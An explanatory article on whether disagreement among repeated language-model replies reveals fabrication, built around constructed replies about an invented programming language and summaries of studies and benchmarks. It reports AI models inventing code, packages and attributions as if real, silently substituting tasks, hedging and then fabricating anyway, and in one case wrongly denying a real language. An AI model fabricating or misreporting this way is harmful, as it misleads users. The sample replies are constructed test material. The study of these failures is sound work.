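# Disagreement between repeated answers as a sign that a language model is describing something that does not exist

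## What happens when the same request about an invented language is sent many times

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing and computer code, and it can then answer questions, translate and write programs. It can also produce fluent, detailed text about things that do not exist, such as invented court cases or software packages. Researchers usually call such output hallucination, a word that also covers ordinary mistakes. Fabrication is a narrower term for a reply that gives details about a nonexistent thing as though it were real.

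Fabrication is hard to catch when there is no correct answer to compare with. One proposal is to send the model the same request several times and check whether the replies agree. The theory is that a model repeats what it has learned, but makes up something different each time when it has learned nothing. Several research groups have built detectors on this theory. Others have measured fabrications that recur across replies, and some prefer to check directly whether the thing exists. Invented languages are useful for examining this dispute because when a language exists only as a name, no statement about its grammar can be correct.

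### Ten replies about Quilvex

Suppose a user sends a language model the request "Write a function in Quilvex that reverses a list" ten times, each time in a fresh session so that no reply can influence the next. Quilvex is an invented programming language that has a name but no grammar, manual or software to run it. The ten replies below are constructed examples, not the output of a real model.

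| Reply | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | A refusal: Quilvex is not a known language, and the user should supply documentation |
| 2 | `def reverse_list(items):` and, indented below it, `return items[::-1]` |
| 3 | `fn reverse(xs: List) -> List { ret xs.rev() }` |
| 4 | A refusal: the name may be a misspelling, and a Python version is on offer |
| 5 | `(define (reverse-list xs) (fold cons nil xs))` |
| 6 | A warning that Quilvex may not exist, then `func reverseList(arr) { return arr.reverse(); }` |
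| 7 | `function Reverse(L)`, a loop on the next lines, and a closing `end` |
| 8 | The same program as reply 2 |
| 9 | A refusal: no such language exists |
| 10 | `weave reverse <- seq : flip seq ;;` |

Three of the ten replies are refusals. Reply 6 is a hedged compliance, meaning it warns the user and then supplies the invented content anyway. Replies 3, 5, 7 and 10 present four grammars that cannot all belong to one language. Replies 2 and 8 are working Python code that reverses a list, and their only error is labelling it as the invented language.

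All of these kinds of reply occur in practice. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models with openly available weights 270 impossible programming requests, which named a package, compiler flag or language feature that does not exist, or asked for something mathematically impossible. The models produced ungrounded code 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. Most of the other replies were sensible repairs, such as correcting a misspelled name. Among the fabrications, 66% came with no caveat and 19% were hedged. About 43% would compile and run, and were false only in a comment, a name or the surrounding explanation. Replies 2 and 8 have the same problem.

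Those percentages do not predict how much one model's replies to the same request about Quilvex would vary. They describe how 17 models divided over 270 requests, with each model answering each request once and all but one running at a setting that removes deliberate randomness. A refusal rate of 31% could come from models that waver on every request, or from models that always refuse some requests and never refuse others. The results lean toward the second explanation, since differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and 33 requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models.

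As of December 2026, no published study appears to have sent a model the same bare request in an invented language many times and measured how much the replies differ. The closest study concerns invented software packages. According to Help Net Security's *Package hallucination*, researchers at three American universities took 500 prompts that had already produced nonexistent package names and repeated each one ten times. For languages, any prediction has to be based on how models generate text and on what researchers have observed in similar cases.

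### How chance enters a reply

A model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a line break. At each step, the model uses all the text so far, including the user's request, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it picks a token that marks the end.

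Picking a token usually means sampling, or drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives sampling as the unsurprising reason why ChatGPT answers the same question differently on different occasions. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, a token's probability is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*, where *p* is its probability at temperature 1.

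Suppose that three keywords could open a function in Quilvex, with probabilities 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. At temperature 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which raises the first to about 0.945 and lowers the others to about 0.038 and 0.017. As the temperature falls toward zero, the probability of the most likely keyword approaches one, and at zero the software picks the most likely token every time.

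This procedure does not distinguish facts from inventions. The model computes a list of probabilities for the next token before the first keyword of a program, whether the language is Python or Quilvex. Repeated answers may vary more for Quilvex because several tokens may share the probability, while for Python a single token may hold nearly all of it.

### Why the inventions differ

For a real language such as Python, a model's training data contain a vast number of functions, and almost every one opens with `def`. The function's name is followed by parentheses, a colon and an indented line. At each of those points, the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. Ten replies to "Write a function in Python that reverses a list" will still differ a little, for example in whether they use a slice or a loop, or call the variable `items` or `lst`, but they will all define the function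 with the same syntax.

The training data fix none of this for Quilvex, so the ten replies diverge within a few tokens even though they start from the same text. The function keyword could be `def`, `fn`, `func`, `function`, `define` or a new word, and each has some probability. Rust and a few similar languages use `fn`, and they put types after the argument names, an arrow before the result type, and braces around the body. If the model samples `fn`, all of those become more likely, and the result looks like reply 3. If it samples an opening parenthesis and `define`, the text so far resembles Scheme, and more parentheses follow, as in reply 5. By the time the program needs a command for printing, few choices are still likely.

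There is a tidy mathematical picture of this narrowing in *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), which describes a model trained only on artificial languages, with a fresh language for every training sequence. The model never sees the rules. To predict the next token well it has to infer, from the tokens so far, which language produced them. In symbols, the best possible prediction is

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(language | text so far) × p(next token | language, text so far),

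where the sum runs over all the languages that might be in play. Each language gets a weight according to how well it explains the text so far, and the prediction is the weighted average. As the text grows, the weight concentrates on the language that generated it, and the predictions sharpen.

Ordinary models train on real text and may not follow the formula exactly, but the analogy helps explain what happens with Quilvex. In that training, there is always a true language to find. Quilvex has none, so after the request ends, the only evidence about its grammar is what the model has just written. The weights still concentrate on whatever language the first few random draws happened to resemble, and the rest of the program follows that language's rules consistently. This is why a fabricated program can look consistent on its own even though ten of them contradict one another.

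Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such turning points in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They went through a GPT-3.5 reply token by token, substituted other tokens that the model had rated as fairly probable, and had the model finish the text many times from each substitution. They then tested statistically whether the distribution of final answers changed abruptly at some position, and in many replies it did. On one question about an actress, the model favoured the correct answer, Robin Tunney, up to the 34th token, where the distribution shifted abruptly to a wrong one, Mia Sara. Some forks occurred at unexpected places, such as punctuation marks. GPT-3.5 is an old model and the questions concerned real things, so how often it forked is of historical interest only. The same mechanism applies to current models, because they also produce text one token at a time.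 Bigelow and colleagues illustrate it with a story that begins with Billy waking up in either a hotel or a spaceship, and the choice between beginning a function with `fn` or `(define` is much the same.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis, describes a related tendency called "hallucination snowballing", in which a model overcommits to a first error and makes further errors that are consistent with it. This process produces internal consistency by default, so the consistency of a single Quilvex program is no evidence that the language is real.

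### The arithmetic of agreement

The probability that two samples agree by chance on a single choice is the sum of the squared probabilities of the options. For the three keywords above, that is 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 0.6.

A short program might involve 12 such choices, such as the function keyword, the block marker, the print command, the comment sign and the way to write a list. If the choices are independent and two Quilvex samples agree on each with probability 0.6, they agree on all 12 with probability 0.6¹², or about 0.2%. For a well-documented language, where the probability of agreement on each choice might be 0.99, the figure is 0.99¹², or about 89%. Ten samples make 45 pairs, so on these assumptions the expected number of matching pairs is about 40 for the well-documented language and about 0.1, or effectively none, for Quilvex.

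The 0.6 describes a model that favours one keyword, giving it a probability of 75%. Even with moderate preferences like this, repeated answers will rarely agree on all of a dozen open choices. This is the strongest argument for expecting disagreement about invented languages.

Two qualifications apply here, and the first is temperature. At 0.5, the same three keywords have probabilities of 0.945, 0.038 and 0.017, so two samples agree on one choice with probability of about 0.895 and on all 12 about 27% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes complete agreement more than a hundred times as common without any further training on Quilvex, so a count of matching replies means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

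Real choices are also not independent. Once a program starts with `def`, a colon and an indented line are almost certain to follow, so the 12 choices may amount to two or three. In the extreme case where the first choice settles all the others, two samples would agree completely 60% of the time instead of 0.2%. Real programs presumably fall somewhere in between, and nobody has measured where. Replies 2 and 8 show how a match can arise without any knowledge of Quilvex. Both happened to begin with `def`, which left few choices open.

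Comparing the replies also requires deciding what counts as agreement. Replies 3 and 7 both reverse a list, so in one sense they mean the same thing, but they contradict each other as descriptions of Quilvex because one uses braces where the other uses `end`. Any score that groups samples by meaning, such as semantic entropy, will give a different result depending on whether it compares what the code does or what the code implies about Quilvex's syntax.

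### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, all ten replies are in principle identical, because the software takes the most likely token at every step. Depending on where those tokens lead, the user gets either ten refusals or ten copies of the Python-like program, which is still a fabrication even though the copies agree.

Thinking Machines notes that replies from commercial services still vary when the temperature is zero. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* gives an example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ yields 0, while doing the subtraction first yields 0.1. The order depends on how many other users' requests the service processes in the same batch. When Thinking Machines' researchers sent 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters, they got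 80 distinct replies, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces similar variation to batch size and the number and version of graphics processors. It finds the effect worst in reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

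A rounding difference changes the output only where two tokens are nearly tied for most likely. A plausible conjecture is that an invented language produces more near-ties than a real one, since several keywords may be about equally good, so answers might differ a little even at temperature zero. 80 distinct texts may also have fewer than 80 distinct meanings, because changing one adjective is enough to make a text count as new. Sampling at a temperature well above zero is a better way to use disagreement as a signal than relying on rounding differences.

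### What the name contributes

Even an invented name usually gives the model some information to work with. If the language had been called "QuilScript", the ending would have made the replies more like descriptions of JavaScript and TypeScript. "Quil++" would have made them more like descriptions of C++, and "QuilLisp" would have led to more parentheses. Quilvex begins like Quill, the name of several real software projects, so the replies may include details from those.

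*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for fabrication, makes up natural-sounding names for nonexistent animals, plants and medicines by mixing parts of existing names. One of its prompts is about an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. The name looks like a species name, and *lusitanica* is Latin for "from Lusitania", roughly modern Portugal. Ten invented descriptions could easily all place the animal in Portugal because of this clue in its name.

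Software names can suggest even more of an answer. In one request, Dasu and colleagues asked for help using `dotenv-vault-lite`, a package that does not exist, to load settings from a file. A real package called `dotenv` does that job. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model they tested, responded with an installation command, a call to a `config` function, and options for the file's path and encoding, which is roughly the interface of the real `dotenv`. Sixteen of the 17 models fabricated an answer to that request. In the arithmetic above, a suggestive name moves the agreement on each choice from 0.6 toward 0.99, even though the package, like Quilvex, does not exist.

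When a language's name gives no hint of what the language is like, the model falls back on the most common conventions in its training data, so its replies tend to be similar. Leonardo (2024), for example, asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to create the basic syntax of a programming language called `fwfvevetgh34gdfvdrrtg`, easy to use and hard to debug, and the first line of code in the reply was `var x = 10`. This fits the pattern, but it is a single anecdote, and Leonardo openly asked for an invention.

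### When models drift into a familiar language

Systematic evidence of such habits comes from real languages. In *Programming Language Confusion*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a model is asked for code in one language and answers in another. In their opening example, CodeLlama-13B is asked for a Java function that finds the last two digits of a factorial and returns one in Python. They ran ten models at temperature zero on six collections of tasks. On tasks spread over 13 languages, the share of programs in the requested language ranged from 74% for StarCoder2-15B to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B.

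For every model, more than 92% of the programs written in the wrong language were valid code in that language. Moumoula and colleagues call Python a "universal attractor", but their figures support this only in part, since Python was the most common wrong language for five of the ten models, Java for four and JavaScript for one. Many programs were also in a close relative of the requested language, such as Java instead of C# or JavaScript instead of TypeScript. Running StarCoder2 at reduced numerical precision, a common way to fit a model onto cheaper hardware, cut its share of correct-language programs from 74% to 52%, and 87% of the wrong-language programs were then in Python.

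When the prompt included an explicit keyword for the language, seven of the ten models stayed in the right language more than 99% of the time. The Quilvex request also names its language, but the word "Java" helps because training has tied it to many patterns, and "Quilvex" has no such patterns. It therefore seems reasonable to expect models to fall back on their defaults, which is why two of the ten programs in the constructed example are Python-like.

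Better models may not solve this problem. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) examines a rare but real notation for specifying how computer systems should behave, and reports that larger models tended more strongly toward mainstream syntax. It suggests that larger models devote more of their capacity to common languages, but did not measure this. If that explanation is right and also applies to invented languages, a larger model might fabricate Quilvex programs more uniformly than a small one. Disagreement would then be a weaker sign of fabrication in the models that produce the most polished fabrications.

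### Four requests that are easy to confuse

Much of the research that seems relevant to Quilvex is about a different situation. Small changes to the request affect whether a correct answer exists, and therefore what disagreement between answers could mean.

| Request | Is there a correct program? |
|---|---|
| "Write a function in Quilvex that reverses a list" | No; every program is a fabrication |
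| The same request, with a full grammar of Quilvex in the prompt | Yes; the grammar decides |
| "Write a function in Befunge-98 that reverses a list" | Yes; the language is rare but real |
| "Make up a language called Quilvex and reverse a list in it" | Many programs are acceptable |

When the prompt includes a grammar for an invented language, the model can learn the rules from the prompt, as it learns Python's from training data. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) tested this with human languages in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*. They disguised French and Latin with ciphers that keep the grammar regular but make the words unrecognisable, and gave the model dictionary entries, sometimes with pages from a grammar book. Each of 1,400 basic test items had its own cipher and so, on the surface, its own new language. In one item, the model has to translate "the large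 horses". The dictionary gives `jeugzorc` for "horse", and the grammar rules make `jeugzorvàt` the correct plural and `jeugzorcçà` a mistake, just as French has *chevaux* and not *chevals*. The researchers could therefore mark every translation as right or wrong. They found that the model did learn from the explanations, but less well as the grammar became more complex.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses prompts that define two invented languages and ask for translation between them. The suffix `-qw` marks the past tense in one language and the future in the other, so a model cannot translate correctly by always linking it to the same tense. For code, *Narcissus* (2026) warns that including a grammar in the prompt does not replace training on the language, and that the programs a model proposes may break that grammar. Ten replies to such a prompt may well disagree because the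 task is difficult, even though it has an answer, so their disagreement would not be a sign that the model is describing something that does not exist.

Rare real languages are the most likely to cause false alarms, because to a model they can look nearly the same as an invented language given only by name. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma, 2026) tests models on five deliberately strange programming languages, including Brainfuck, Whitespace and Befunge-98. Public code repositories in these languages are between 340 and more than 60,000 times scarcer than repositories in Python. All five can express any program that Python can, so correct answers exist. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) examines the words that models coin when they translate into Irish, which has living speakers but thin coverage in the training data. Disagreement between samples about such a word would be a reasonable sign that the word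 is invented, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Irish is invented too.

A model can also wrongly deny that a real language exists. In the forum thread *ChatGPT Hollywood code*, a user of Hollywood, a real programming language with a small following, reports asking ChatGPT about it. The reply began with an apology and a denial that any such language existed. If ten requests all produced that denial, the answers would be consistent even though they were wrong.

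When a user explicitly asks for a made-up language, a made-up language is a good answer, and variety among the replies may even be welcome. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies which properties of code help a model learn to reason. For that study, GPT-4o-mini rewrote real programs in an "imaginary programming language", replacing the real keywords with fictional ones and keeping the structure intact. One Python line that appends a full stop and a lower-case letter to a list became `glorf add '.' ⊕ lower(chr)`. The word `glorf` is as baseless as anything in the ten Quilvex replies, but it could not mislead the people who had asked for an invented language.

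The answers depend on how the request is worded. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of whether the sound of a word can suggest its meaning, GPT-4 supplied 68 words of an artificial language, one at a time, at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers tried several prompts and chose one that said the language was made up, because this kept the model from answering with words from real foreign languages. A user who only names Quilvex doesn't tell the model that the language is made up, and replies 2 and 8 contain such borrowed words.

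Some prompts combine fixed rules with invention. *ConlangCrafter* (2025), a system that constructs whole languages, gives a model the sounds, grammar and any existing vocabulary of a new language, then prompts it to translate from English and invent a fitting word wherever one is missing. Ten translations from the same prompt should agree on word order, which the grammar determines, but may differ on any word missing from the vocabulary.

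## Why some replies refuse and others invent code

Early random choices explain why the seven programs in the constructed example differ, but not why replies 1, 4 and 9, which came from the same model and prompt, contain no Quilvex code. A user might expect a model with no information about a language to decline every time, so the inventions need explaining first.

### Guessing begins in pretraining

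In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The dates vary much as the Quilvex programs do, even though Kalai, unlike Quilvex, exists.

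Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the two stages of training. The model first learns to match the patterns of a huge body of text (pretraining), and developers then adjust it to give useful and accurate answers (post-training).

Their argument about pretraining compares producing a true statement with the simpler task of recognising one. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training data with an equal number of plausible errors, and a classifier has to sort them. A language model can act as the classifier by labelling a statement valid whenever it assigns that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model

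error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do for birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. The term δ compares two totals for the statements labelled valid, namely the probability that the model gives them and the probability that the training data give them. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the totals differed much, simply scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's fit to the data.

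The formula implies that a model that fits its data well will produce false birthdays if nothing in the data separates them from true ones. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays are arbitrary. For arbitrary facts, the share that appear only once in the training data is a rough lower bound on the expected hallucination rate. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

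Quilvex never appears in the training data. The theorem about arbitrary facts doesn't strictly apply here, because it assumes that each question has one correct answer besides "I don't know", and for Quilvex "I don't know" is the only acceptable kind of reply. The reasoning still seems to apply. Text on the internet presumably contains many requests for code followed by code, and very few followed by a statement that the language doesn't exist. A model that imitates such text will usually continue with code.

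More thinking fixes some other errors, but it can't fill this gap. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably gets the correct answer, 1, by spelling out the word. It can do this because the prompt contains everything needed to count the letters, whereas a bare request about Quilvex contains nothing a model could use to work out its grammar.

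### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle remove the guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a fixed database and output "I don't know" when it found none. They argue that guessing persists because of how developers measure progress. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

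Suppose that, given the evidence a model has, there is a 2% chance that Quilvex is a real language with Python-like syntax. Under right-or-wrong marking, a Python-like program has an expected score of 0.02 and a refusal scores 0, so the program is the better choice, as it would be with any chance above zero. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the test's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* at 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the program's expected score falls to 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96, and a refusal, which still scores 0, becomes the better choice.

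Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives. They examined the scoring rules of existing tests and proved that guessing is the best strategy under most of them, but they did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare the results. They also acknowledge that several post-training methods reduce hallucination. Pressure from tests plausibly explains why guessing persists in general, but it can't explain why one model would refuse three times out of ten. That depends on what happens inside the model when it processes the request.

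### A default refusal that familiarity suppresses

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, each tending to be active for a recognisable kind of input. They found some features that were active for names of people, films, cities and songs that the model could answer questions about, and others that were active for names it could not. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline questions about famous names, and strengthening the "known" feature made it fabricate facts about unfamiliar ones.

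Researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress this default, and the model answers. When asked about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model declines because the default stays active. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model made up an answer about Batkin.

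The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a well-known paper that he did not write. Anthropic attributes this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the refusal, though the model had no paper of his to recall. On this account, fabrication happens when a model recognises a name but does not know the information requested about it.

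A similar mismatch may explain why models so often fabricate software packages. Dasu and colleagues found that the 17 models they tested fabricated answers to 94% of requests naming a nonexistent package for npm, the main JavaScript registry. Names like `dotenv-vault-lite` consist entirely of familiar parts. The models fabricated answers to only 14% of requests that misspelled a real package's name. If familiarity suppresses refusal, Quilvex should draw more refusals than `dotenv-vault-lite`, because fewer of its parts are recognisable. But the rest of the request, about writing a function that reverses a list, is very familiar and may make refusal less likely.

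The same account helps explain why larger models improve more on some requests than on others. Some of Dasu and colleagues' requests were theoretically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream with a fixed amount of memory. For these, the fabrication rate fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest. For plausible nonexistent things, such as packages, compiler flags and language features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. Textbooks explain why certain algorithms are impossible, and a larger model can learn more of those explanations, but no textbook explains that Quilvex does not exist.

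Both studies of internal features used models from 2024, and newer models may not have the same balance between default refusal and familiarity. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested one of the Gemma 2 models and its successor, Gemma 3. When asked to define an invented technical term, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 supplied a meaning 28% of the time, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did so 87% of the time. This kind of test can't show whether the internal mechanism changed, but it does show that a default refusal found in one generation of models may offer little protection in the next.

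### How one prompt can lead to both

Suppose that a reply about Quilvex can open in two ways. One opening, such as "I'm not familiar with", leads to a refusal, and the other, such as "Here's a function", leads to code. The model gives each opening a raw score, which the software converts into a probability. If the refusal's score is higher by an amount *s*, then at temperature *T*

p(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*/*T*)).

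*s* should be well above zero when the "can't answer" features are strongly active and well below zero when familiarity suppresses them. An unfamiliar name in an otherwise familiar request might leave *s* near zero. The table shows the probability that ten replies will then include at least one refusal and at least one program.

| Refusal's lead, *s* | Chance that one reply refuses, at temperature 1 | Chance of a mixture in ten replies, at temperature 1 | The same, at temperature 0.5 |
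|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 73% | 96% | 72% |
| 2 | 88% | 72% | 17% |
| 4 | 98% | 17% | 0.3% |

If code leads by the same amount instead, the chance of a mixture is the same. In the constructed example, three of the ten replies are refusals, which corresponds to a lead for code of about 0.85. At temperature zero, the replies are either all refusals or all code.

This explanation is an inference from the internal studies and from how sampling works, and the numbers are only illustrative. Dasu and colleagues took only one reply per prompt, so their benchmark can't confirm the explanation.

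Dasu and colleagues did sample a few requests again. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, ran at temperature 1 and used up its whole output allowance on reasoning in ten requests. They had classed nine of those ten replies as degenerate, meaning that the user received nothing useful. On a second attempt, six of the nine became refusals. The same prompt therefore led to different outcomes, but this is only a small hint about the case in the table, because these replies changed from no answer to a refusal, not between a refusal and a fabrication.

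### Warnings followed by code

A reply's opening words do not always determine whether it will invent code. A reply that warns that Quilvex may not exist can then stop, ask for documentation, or continue with "but here is what it might look like". Reply 6 in the constructed example did the last of these, which is hedged compliance. Dasu and colleagues count such replies as fabrications because the user still ends up with ungrounded code.

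Hedged compliance was more common in the models that fabricated least. It accounted for 4% of the fabrications from the two oldest models, CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, and 29% of those from the three models with the lowest fabrication rates. Dasu and colleagues interpret this to mean that models first learn to flag a suspect request and only later learn to refuse it. The interpretation is reasonable, but the trend across all 17 models was weak (a correlation of −0.46, with a *p*-value of 0.06). If the interpretation is right, models should attach warnings to more of their Quilvex programs as they improve, before they stop writing such programs.

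Besides the confident and hedged fabrications, another 13% were task substitutions, in which the model solved a different problem or dropped one of the requirements without saying so. Only 1.5% were degenerate, consisting of placeholders, repeated text or no answer. These shares are approximate, because the AI model that sorted the replies agreed with human labels on the type of fabrication only 67% of the time. It agreed with them 94% of the time on whether a reply was a fabrication, a refusal or a correct answer.

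Some confident fabrications include details that a reader might reasonably take as signs of real documentation. When asked to use a nonexistent flag for the Rust compiler, the model gpt-oss 120B described the flag as unstable, listed the commands needed to install a suitable version of the compiler, and added a troubleshooting table. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest fabrication rate, attributed a nonexistent package for cleaning up web-page code to Microsoft.

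In 18% of the fabrications about nonexistent packages, flags and similar things, the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it, as in replies 2 and 8. Checking the imports would not catch these fabrications, because the imported packages are all real.

Dasu and colleagues also included 91 solvable requests, made by changing the impossible ones as little as possible, for example by replacing a fictional package with a real one that does the same job. Across all 17 models, only one of the 1,547 replies to these was a wrongful refusal. For tasks like these, then, a refusal is strong evidence that something is wrong with the request. This may not hold for obscure languages, because the solvable requests used six of the most popular ones, and ChatGPT wrongly refused a request by denying that Hollywood existed.

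### Requests that presuppose the language exists

The prompt "Write a function in Quilvex" presupposes that Quilvex exists. Jung and Gonen's benchmark shows how much such a presupposition can matter. It contains 62,411 nonexistent concepts, of which 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are names of things such as events, festivals and books.

Jung and Gonen invented technical terms by replacing about half the words in real ones, sometimes with new words spliced from existing ones. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". They invented names by joining a common pattern to a distinctive word or phrase from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded every candidate that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A concept absent from the collection could still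 exist, and 4.6% of the subset they checked by web search seemed to be real. Removing those concepts did not change the findings.

Six widely used open models answered questions about the full set. They wrongly treated the concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and supplied a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Each model's average rate across all question types ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

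The gap is wider in some newer models. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Google model in the study, treated invented technical terms as real 6% of the time when asked whether they existed and 42% of the time when asked what they meant. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had similar rates, 7% and 37%. A model can therefore reject a concept when asked whether it exists but still describe it when the question presupposes that it does, which is one reason to ask about existence separately.

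Jung and Gonen suggest that open-ended questions also raise the rate, because they allow more plausible answers than questions about a date or place. Requests for code both presuppose that the language exists and allow many plausible answers. On this evidence, asking "Is there a programming language called Quilvex?" should produce far more refusals than asking for a function in Quilvex, though Jung and Gonen did not test programming requests.

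The tone of a request also seems to matter. Dasu and colleagues put each of their impossible requests into one of ten frames. Models fabricated answers to 64% of requests presented as examples for internal documentation, but only 43% of those in which the user claimed to be learning the language. The rate for bare instructions, like the Quilvex request, was 58%. Frames that added pressure, such as a deadline, had rates in between, so pressure does not seem to be the main cause. Dasu and colleagues think the difference depends on whether the task sounds already approved or still open to question.

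Each request appeared in only one frame, so some of the difference could come from the requests themselves. The order of the frames stayed the same after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request, but the 21-percentage-point gap between documentation and the question-like frames has a wide margin of error, from 8 to 34 points. When sampling a model repeatedly, it is safest to keep the wording fixed, because a change in the balance of refusals and programs could otherwise come from the phrasing rather than from chance.

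### Rare things and nonexistent things look alike

Jung and Gonen's comparison with real concepts suggests that a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the model has identified Quilvex as fictional. They asked the same kinds of questions about common concepts, which appeared at least 500 times in their document collection, and rare ones, which appeared no more than 15 times. They compared how often models declined to answer across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept.

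The rates for nonexistent and rare concepts had a correlation of 0.777, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion. The correlation for nonexistent and common concepts was only 0.306. Part of each correlation could arise because some models decline more often than others, whatever the question. But that would raise both figures, so the large difference between them suggests that models treat rare and nonexistent concepts similarly.

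Models also refused in similar ways when asked about nonexistent and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted refusals into five types, such as expressing uncertainty, asking for context or assuming that the user had made a typo. For a typical model, about 9% of the refusals for nonexistent concepts would have to change type to match the mix for rare concepts, and more than 40% to match the mix for common ones.

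These results concern groups of concepts, so they don't show that any particular rare language would get the same replies as Quilvex. But they fit the familiarity account well, since a model that has barely encountered a name has little to override its default refusal. A refusal is therefore better evidence that the model is unfamiliar with a name than that the name refers to nothing. A mixture of refusals and programs would be ambiguous in the same way, because a real but obscure language could also leave a model close to the boundary between refusing and answering.

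### Fabrications inside refusals

A refusal can still contain invented facts. Jung and Gonen read 64 refusals by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. In 11 of those, or about one in six of all the refusals, at least one claim was false or concerned something that did not exist.

One of Jung and Gonen's examples is the "Delta Air train crash", an event that never happened. Mistral 7B's reply began with sensible doubt, stating that this was not a widely known accident. It then described a different event, a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles International Airport on 1 November 2017, which Jung and Gonen mark as a hallucination.

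For Quilvex, the equivalent would be a refusal that adds "you may be thinking of Quilva, a scripting language from 2014". If Quilva doesn't exist either, the reply has replaced one invented language with another. Someone counting refusals among ten replies would record this one as a success unless they also checked the suggestion. Refusals in different samples could also contradict one another by suggesting different languages.

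### How often newer models push back

Training can change how often models challenge a false premise, and the rate differs widely between developers' models. BullshitBench, a benchmark by Peter Gostev of the model-ranking organisation Arena, consists of 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three AI models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition that still engages with the premise, or acceptance of the nonsense. The project's page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, lists 13 ways of making a question nonsensical. The closest to Quilvex is naming a plausible framework that does not exist, while many of the others misuse real terms.

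Arena's analysis covers 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Clear pushback ranged from 2% of replies for the weakest models to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best results from OpenAI and Google were both 48%, for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's rate more than doubled within a few releases, from 43% for the older Claude Opus 4.1. Arena concludes that specific training choices probably matter more than size, although larger models tended to score higher.

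By 7 May 2026 the benchmark covered 156 configurations. The latest addition, the chat version of GPT-5.5, clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. The partial challenges resemble hedged compliance. Developers have released newer models since then, so these figures don't describe the current frontier.

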